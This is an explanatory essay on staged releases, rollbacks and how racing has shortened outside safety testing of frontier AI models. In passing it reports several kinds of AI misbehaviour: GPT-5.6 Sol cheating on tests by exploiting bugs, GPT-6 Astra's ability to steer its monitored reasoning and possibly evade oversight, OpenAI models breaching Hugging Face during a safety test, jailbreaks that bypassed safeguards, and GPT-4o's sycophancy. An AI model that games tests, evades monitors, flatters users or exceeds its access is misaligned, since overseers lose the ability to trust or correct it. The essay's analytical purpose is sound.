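Harm that takes time to appear is also easy to miss. A version that occasionally drops calendar entries dated six months ahead will seem to work perfectly for a week. How long a company can test a version depends partly on how often it releases. Google points out that a team that releases daily can't run a week-long trial of each version unless the trials overlap, and it strongly advises against overlapping trials because they can distort each other's results.

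Finally, the new version can damage the control group. If both versions use the same database and the new one overloads it, both slow down, and comparing them shows no difference. Google therefore recommends checking results against a fixed standard as well as against the old version.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of this software in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

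But CrowdStrike also sent out small files that listed the suspicious behaviour the software should look for. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a U.S. House hearing that September that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, to all customers at once. The aim was to respond quickly to new attacks. The company classed the files as configuration data and relied on an automatic checking program and the success of earlier files for assurance that new ones were safe.

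CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature added in February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as the software didn't try to read the 21st. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which accepts any value, for that input, so the software never tried to read it. The feature also passed a stress test, and four files that used it worked normally in March and April.

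On July 19, a new file made the software compare the 21st input with a specific value. The checking program approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The software tried to read past the end of its shorter list, and Windows crashed.

None of the tests or earlier files could have triggered this fault, so they provided no evidence about it. Only uses in which the fault could appear count toward the 3/p rule.

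Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. But many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, and the outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed again before they could download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to try restarting first. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and an encrypted machine might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated recovery methods on July 22, and about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29.

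Staging would almost certainly have limited the damage. A machine with the file crashed the next time Windows reported a common type of event to the software, so a first stage of a thousand machines should have revealed the fault within minutes. Even a first stage with 1% of the 8.5 million machines that eventually crashed would have limited the crashes to 85,000.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, monitoring each stage before moving to a wider group. Customers can ask to receive them early, late or not at all. Meyers warned that machines that wait will lack the latest information about threats, which is a disadvantage when attackers move quickly. By the following summer, the software could also detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). This addresses the failed recovery, which staging alone would not have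 fixed.

According to a statement at the U.S. House hearing, another security company, Symantec, had already begun releasing updates gradually after a faulty update crashed its customers' machines in 2007.

### How Knight Capital's reversal made things worse

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

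Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to start that day. The code reused an old flag, a marker that determines how the software handles an order. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005, Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and controlled when it stopped, but didn't retest the function.

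From July 27, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, a few each day. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The early stages couldn't show whether the new code worked, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and the servers had no real orders from it to process.

When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that they had been filled.

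Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so the flagged orders now activated it there too.

The old version had been safe for years only because no order carried the flag. By August 1 some orders did, so going back to the old code safely also required Knight to stop accepting flagged orders. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been safer still, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

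Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. The detection formula gives the chance that a fault will become visible, which helps only if someone is monitoring for it.

### What a rollback needs

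A rollback needs an earlier version that works under current conditions, which Knight didn't have. Operators can keep such a version ready by running the old and new versions side by side and moving users between them. Google describes the switch as a simple routing change, though running both versions takes twice as many computers.

The old version must also be able to read any data the new one has written. If a new version of a shop's software splits each customer's address into three fields, the old version may find no address at all. Developers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats, and only later releasing one that saves addresses in the new format. They can then return to the previous version without losing orders.

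A working old version doesn't help if it can't reach the machines that need it, as CrowdStrike found. This is less of a problem for a company that runs the software on its own computers.

Staff also need to practice rollbacks, because one that nobody has tried may fail like any other untested release. After its outage, CrowdStrike put rollback testing on its list of improvements. Staff should also practice deciding when to stop, since Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute it hesitated.

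A rollback can also bring back old faults. If the new version fixed a security flaw, returning to the old one exposes users to that flaw again, when attackers may already have studied the fix. The company then has to choose between two faulty versions or switch off the affected feature.

### Waymo's retreat from the freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used a different kind of rollback, restricting where its cars may drive. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo suspended these rides in May 2026 to update how its software handled construction zones, but continued rides on city streets in the cities with freeway service. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its cars could enter these zones at speed because they either failed to recognise them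 or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

Waymo resumed its freeway rides, but the repair hadn't fully fixed the problem. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps Waymo took after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but again kept its city service running.

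Unlike restoring old software, narrowing use works even if no earlier version could handle the situation. Waymo could also do it immediately, since it owns all the cars. But it works only when the fault is limited to a place or task that the company can switch off. About nine days after the ban, Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for people directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Police also direct traffic on city streets, so staying off freeways can't remove the second fault.

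The return to the freeways was in effect a new release and needed its own stages. Thousands of uneventful freeway trips would have provided little evidence that the repair worked unless some of them passed a closed lane.

### What racing does to the stages

A company in a race can shorten its stages. If the calendar company ends its 1% stage after one day instead of three, its chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 fault falls from 95% to 63%. It could instead give the new version to 3% of users for one day, which restores the 95% chance but triples the number of people at risk from any fault that staff are slow to notice. Even with a larger group, staff also can't find in one day a fault that takes a week to develop.

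A company can also skip the stages, as CrowdStrike did for its small files. Neither that case nor Knight's is evidence about racing, though. CrowdStrike was trying to keep up with attackers rather than beat a competitor. At the U.S. House hearing, a congressman quoted an article saying that some of the company's engineers had been given two months for a year's work, but that work was on hunting for threats in cloud systems, and the root-cause analysis doesn't connect it with the July update. Knight had to be ready for a date set by the exchange, only four weeks after regulators approved the programme. That suggests time pressure, but the order doesn't find that haste caused the missed server.

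Third, a company may use stages to release sooner. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, list faster development and fewer outages among the benefits of automating these checks at Google. If each month of testing halves the number of defects, and the early stages catch three-quarters of the remaining defects, a company can cut two months of testing and still give most users a product with as few defects as before. But the first users get four times as many. In a percentage rollout, these users are a random sample and may not know they are testers. In a restricted release, which AI developers sometimes use, the company can choose people who have agreed to the risk.

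Staged deployment could also make a race to release less harmful. A company that wants to be first can announce its product when it releases it to 1% of users, then expand access as slowly as the evidence requires. This works if the company benefits from announcing first. If it benefits instead from signing up customers before a rival does, it has as much reason to rush the stages as it had to rush testing.

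## How competition has affected the testing of frontier models

A company that wants to release a frontier model before its rivals can save time by shortening the testing window, which is the time testers have with the model before its public release. Developers sometimes report the window's length in the model's system card, a safety document they publish at launch, and testers sometimes give it in their own reports.

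### How long outside testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures, using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and then spot-checking and correcting the results. The table below shows most of the collection. The last two rows come from METR (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The last column converts each figure into weekdays.

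| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruiting began about seven months before release | Unknown |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
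| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "A limited amount of testing time" | Unknown |

Reported testing windows have not shortened steadily since GPT-4. METR's windows grew from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then shrank to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The shortest window in the table, for Claude Opus 4.6, is fairly recent, but it involved a different tester and a different developer, Anthropic. People often describe the change since GPT-4 as a fall from months to days, which may be right, but GPT-4's system card doesn't give how long each expert had access.

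The list may also be unrepresentative because it includes only models with a published testing duration. Many others had outside tests of unknown length, and some of those tests may have been even shorter, since developers have little reason to publish an embarrassing figure.

### What the length of a window leaves out

Testers don't necessarily spend their whole access period testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release, but its evaluation took three weeks. METR's testing period for o3 was 15 days according to the system card and three weeks according to METR. Both figures would be correct if the system card counted only working days.

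Testers may also need time to design their tests. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, ten days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

When preparation takes a fixed amount of time, shortening the testing window cuts testing by a larger proportion than it cuts the window. Suppose a team needs five days to write tasks that each take eight hours to run, and can run ten copies of a model at once, which allows 30 attempts a day. In a 20-day window, 15 days remain for 450 attempts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 150 attempts. In a six-day window, the team can make only 30 attempts and can reliably find only faults that occur at least about once in ten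 attempts. The window is 70% shorter, but the rarest fault the team can reliably find is 15 times as common. A team that can reuse old tasks loses much less.

Testers may not get full use of the model either. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they often share one connection with other groups and quickly reach its usage limits. If five teams shared the capacity in the example, each could make only 90 attempts in 15 days.

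The version that outside testers examine may also differ from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. With GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, after only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards.

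Some testing problems would remain even with unlimited time. METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

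None of these figures measures a developer's own testing. AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 don't mean that Anthropic tested the model for only three days. Developers can start testing much earlier and know more about the model. But they decide when to release it and lose money if they wait, so a careful internal test isn't a full substitute for an outside one.

### The European benchmark

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Another standard, AEF-1, says that evaluations of substantially novel systems often need at least that long.

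Of the testing windows whose length is known, only GPT-5's could have met this benchmark. METR first received the model on July 10, 2025, 20 weekdays before the August 7 release. METR worked for about three of those four weeks, and miclchen notes that public information doesn't show whether METR's access lasted until the release. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

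This doesn't prove that any developer broke the code. The 20 days are for an evaluation, so a company might meet that figure through testing by its own staff and still give an outside group three days. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than a new one. But a developer that relies on that argument should be able to show that its update is small.

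### Whether rivals have moved release dates

A company might give outsiders little time to test a model because it is racing a rival, but also because it worries about leaks or doesn't want criticism. To show that it is racing, we need evidence that a rival affected its schedule.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. The report was based on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

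This is direct testimony about the company's motives, but the sources are anonymous. It can't describe every tester's experience, because METR had access to o3 for two or three weeks that month.

GPT-5.2 is a more specific case. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring a "code red" that moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Press reports before the launch said competition had led OpenAI to bring the release forward from later in December. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release.

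OpenAI disputed the connection. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason the model came out that week. Selected customers had already tested it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before the code red.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can finish a model in November and still release it two weeks earlier than planned. But the case is weak evidence about safety testing. The employees who favored a delay reportedly wanted more time to develop the model, and the customers were testing its performance, so OpenAI may have given up improvements rather than safety checks.

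By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test models, as American companies raced to get them to market. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, partly blamed the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't easily demand more time. Testers would have this problem even with a company that had no rivals, but competition gives developers more to lose by granting each extra week.

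### Shorter intervals between models

Developers also release models more often than they used to. OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, although it released GPT-4 Turbo in between. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 69 days after giving GPT-5.6 Sol to its "trusted partners" on June 26, the date R&D World reports. Anthropic took 73 days to get from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The time between named versions is only a rough measure of release pace, because companies decide what to call a new model.

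A company can release software more often and still test each version for a long time, as Mozilla did by preparing several versions of Firefox at once. An AI company that releases a model every 70 days has about 50 weekdays between releases, so it could give testers 20 weekdays with each model without overlapping tests. It is harder to hold back a finished model for four weeks when a rival might launch a better one in the meantime.

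If each model differs only slightly from the last, testers may be able to concentrate on what has changed. But developers can't list every change in a model's behaviour, and testers making a series of short comparisons could easily miss one as gradual as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

### How the companies defend shorter tests

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said the versions it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models, though a former technical employee called testing unfinished versions bad practice.

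Automation can fit a lot of work into a short time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue the search after release. On 10,000 chips, 700,000 GPU hours would take less than three days.

But a search for jailbreaks doesn't find every kind of fault, and automated tests can themselves be faulty. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after the model's release because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. More computing power wouldn't have prevented that error. People still need time to check whether a test measures what it should.

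The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run one especially demanding test only on older, less capable models. In this test, developers give a model extra training on a dangerous task, such as one related to biological weapons, to see how much help it could provide at worst. OpenAI replied that no standard required it for every model. That may be true, but it doesn't address the concern that the newer models were more dangerous.

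Testing models during training could relieve some of the time pressure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model could cause harm before its release, while the developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, which supports his argument. OpenAI required alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra before staff could use it, and at first restricted its use inside the company.

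Early tests don't delay the launch, so a company in a race has less reason to skip them. But they can't find faults that later training introduces, so some tests have to wait for the final version.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities, but outside testers still had limited time with it. AISI found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of bad intentions. Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that this and other abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether the model does so. It also couldn't complete its tests of Astra on longer tasks that involve taking actions. AISI said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, but it didn't say this was why those tests were unfinished.

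### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI revised it in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The revised framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

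The argument for this clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Its strength depends on how many of them would do so. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has a million users and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, misuses it. If a company with 100 million users removes the same safeguard, there could be as many as 1,000 more people misusing a model. The change does no extra harm if all of them would otherwise have switched to the rival, but the rival's model is a weak justification if most of them wouldn't have.

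The requirement to stay more careful than the rival should stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the least careful developer can still influence how careful the others are. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, at a time when it may be losing customers.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause, regardless of what other developers did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new version, a delay depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

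That worry is reasonable, but a promise to pause is most useful when competition gives a company reason not to, and the new policy drops the promise in that case. In a close race, every company can also tell itself that it isn't clearly ahead, so if all of them had the same policy, none of them might stop.

But developers can sometimes slow down without an agreement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the clause about rivals may change. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

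### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It doesn't ask for an immediate pause or a minimum testing window.

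The published version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported a slightly higher number in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Gottheimer (2026) reported in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* that the number had passed 1,300 by August 4.

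The letter is strong evidence that people who build frontier models feel they are in a race, but weaker evidence that they have no choice. Blaming competition is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of saying one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

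Some employees have made personal sacrifices to back up their words. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as a race between it and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The letter is partly meant to show each company that the others might also accept a slower pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing and said that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing a rival is willing to slow down helps only if each company can also check that the other has done so, which is why the letter calls for technical as well as political tools.

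A national agreement might not be enough. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The letter calls for an international effort but doesn't specify what should happen if one country refuses.

### Whether shorter windows have caused more incidents

The published testing windows can't show whether less testing has led to more harm. There are too few of them, and they involve different testers, models and kinds of test. Counting incidents for each model wouldn't solve the problem, because the number of users and the quality of reporting also vary.

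For example, suppose a model has four weeks of outside testing and 100 million users, and its developer reports ten serious incidents in a year. The next model has one week of outside testing and 300 million users, and the developer reports 45 incidents in a year. Reported incidents per user rose by half, but better monitoring could account for the whole increase. If the developer detected half of all incidents for the first model and three-quarters for the second, the true numbers are 20 and 60, or one for every five million users in both years, so the incident rate did not rise with the shorter testing.

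In September 2026, OpenAI was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that OpenAI was not the only company without one. If developers adopt such policies, the number of known incidents could jump without any change in their models.

More capable models can also cause incidents that older ones couldn't. A model that is bad at hacking won't break into another company's systems, even if it gets little testing. Developers may allow more time for the models that worry them most, so longer testing periods could be associated with more incidents, just as delayed video games had slightly worse ratings. When a model does damage during a safety test, longer testing before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

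Many experts believe that racing is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics, which includes races between countries as well as companies, at an average of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are expert opinions, not measured frequencies.

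## Staged deployment and rollback of frontier models

A developer that has only days to test a model can still limit how many people use it at first. A frontier model may now pass through four stages: use by the developer's own staff, examination by outside testers, restricted release to chosen customers, and general release. Developers sometimes skip a stage or run two at once, and they often change the model along the way.

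Ordinary software companies use the early stages of a release mainly to find faults. AI developers also use them to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, but releasing a model to a random percentage of users does this poorly. If 1,000 of a model's 100 million users would use it to break into computers, a rollout to 1% would reach about ten of them, and one skilled attacker may be enough to do serious damage. A release restricted to vetted organisations might reach none. But a bank's security team uses a model for only a few purposes, so it won't come across most of the faults that students or lonely people would.

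Releasing language models in stages because of possible misuse goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could hold back larger versions but couldn't withdraw those it had already published. In today's restricted releases, the model usually stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud provider, so the developer can still withdraw it.

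### Nine weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

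By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. General release still had to wait for safeguards that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had built.

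A week later, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, but passes many risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, but very little time passed between saying that adequate safeguards didn't exist and relying on them.

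The nine weeks probably weren't enough for defenders to fix every flaw they found. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Since organisations often take weeks to patch even flaws that criminals are already using, many of the flaws that partners found in May were probably still unpatched in June.

Competition also shortened the head start, because a careful developer can keep a dangerous ability away from the public only until another developer releases it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that tests suggested it was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, though AISI had bypassed an earlier version of them.

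Anthropic has since used restricted release as a permanent arrangement as well as a stage before wider release. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that the company offers only to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities without waiting, but Anthropic has to keep checking who qualifies for the restricted version.

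### How OpenAI limited its cyber models

OpenAI opened its early cyber model to more people than Anthropic did with its own. According to Neowin, in April 2026 it gave thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for defensive work. It restricted access more with the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered in May to defenders of critical infrastructure.

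OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so it can help them, for example, test whether a patch works. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses even less and can help with authorised attacks on a live system. OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because the extra training was mainly meant to make it more permissive.

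Vetting can establish who someone is, but not what they will do with the model or whether someone else will take over their account. OpenAI therefore requires stronger login security for the more permissive versions and continues to monitor how people use them.

Developers don't always choose these limits themselves. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

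### What a developer can change after release

The quickest repair is often to change the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. The model reads them before each answer but may not follow them reliably. A developer can also add or adjust classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Other options are to limit access, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Recent cases give a rough idea of how long these take:

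| Change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Same day that OpenAI recognised the problem |
| Withdrawal of a model | Fable 5, June 2026 | Same day as the government's order |
| Full rollback | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |
| New classifier | Fable 5, June 2026 | Less than three weeks |
| Retraining | Major updates to GPT-4o | Five updates in about a year |

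Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and left its older models running. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. During routine coding, the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often than before.

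Anthropic considered the withdrawal unjustified. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison is relevant because people could have used the weaker models instead. Anthropic could switch the model off within hours, but settling whether that had been necessary and what would make the model acceptable took more than two weeks.

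Retraining can correct a fault more deeply than a classifier can, but it can also change the model's other behaviour. A programmer can usually correct a tax calculation without changing the login page. In a model, the same numbers contribute to many kinds of answers, so improving one answer can make another worse. Training a model to refuse more hacking requests might also make it refuse a student's question about debugging. OpenAI's goblin problem spread in a similar way, from one optional personality to the rest of the model.

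Changing how much each training goal counts can have the same effect. Suppose training scores each answer for quality and user approval. An honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Raising that to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

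### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

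OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so how much each change contributed is uncertain.

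Automated tests of the update mostly looked good. In an A/B test (a trial with a control group), the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, yet its launch process had no test for it.

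OpenAI then released the update, giving the positive results from users more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called this decision wrong.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was therefore evaluating the model with much the same measure it had used in training. If users like flattery, testing the model on more of them would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

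By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Most users therefore had the faulty version for about four days, though Sunday's change made the problem milder.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them over the weekend, about 5 million people would have used it. Complaints would have been about a hundredth as common, so OpenAI might have been slower to take them seriously. But it could have spent that time reading a sample of conversations, and the delay would have done much less harm with 99% of users still on the old version.

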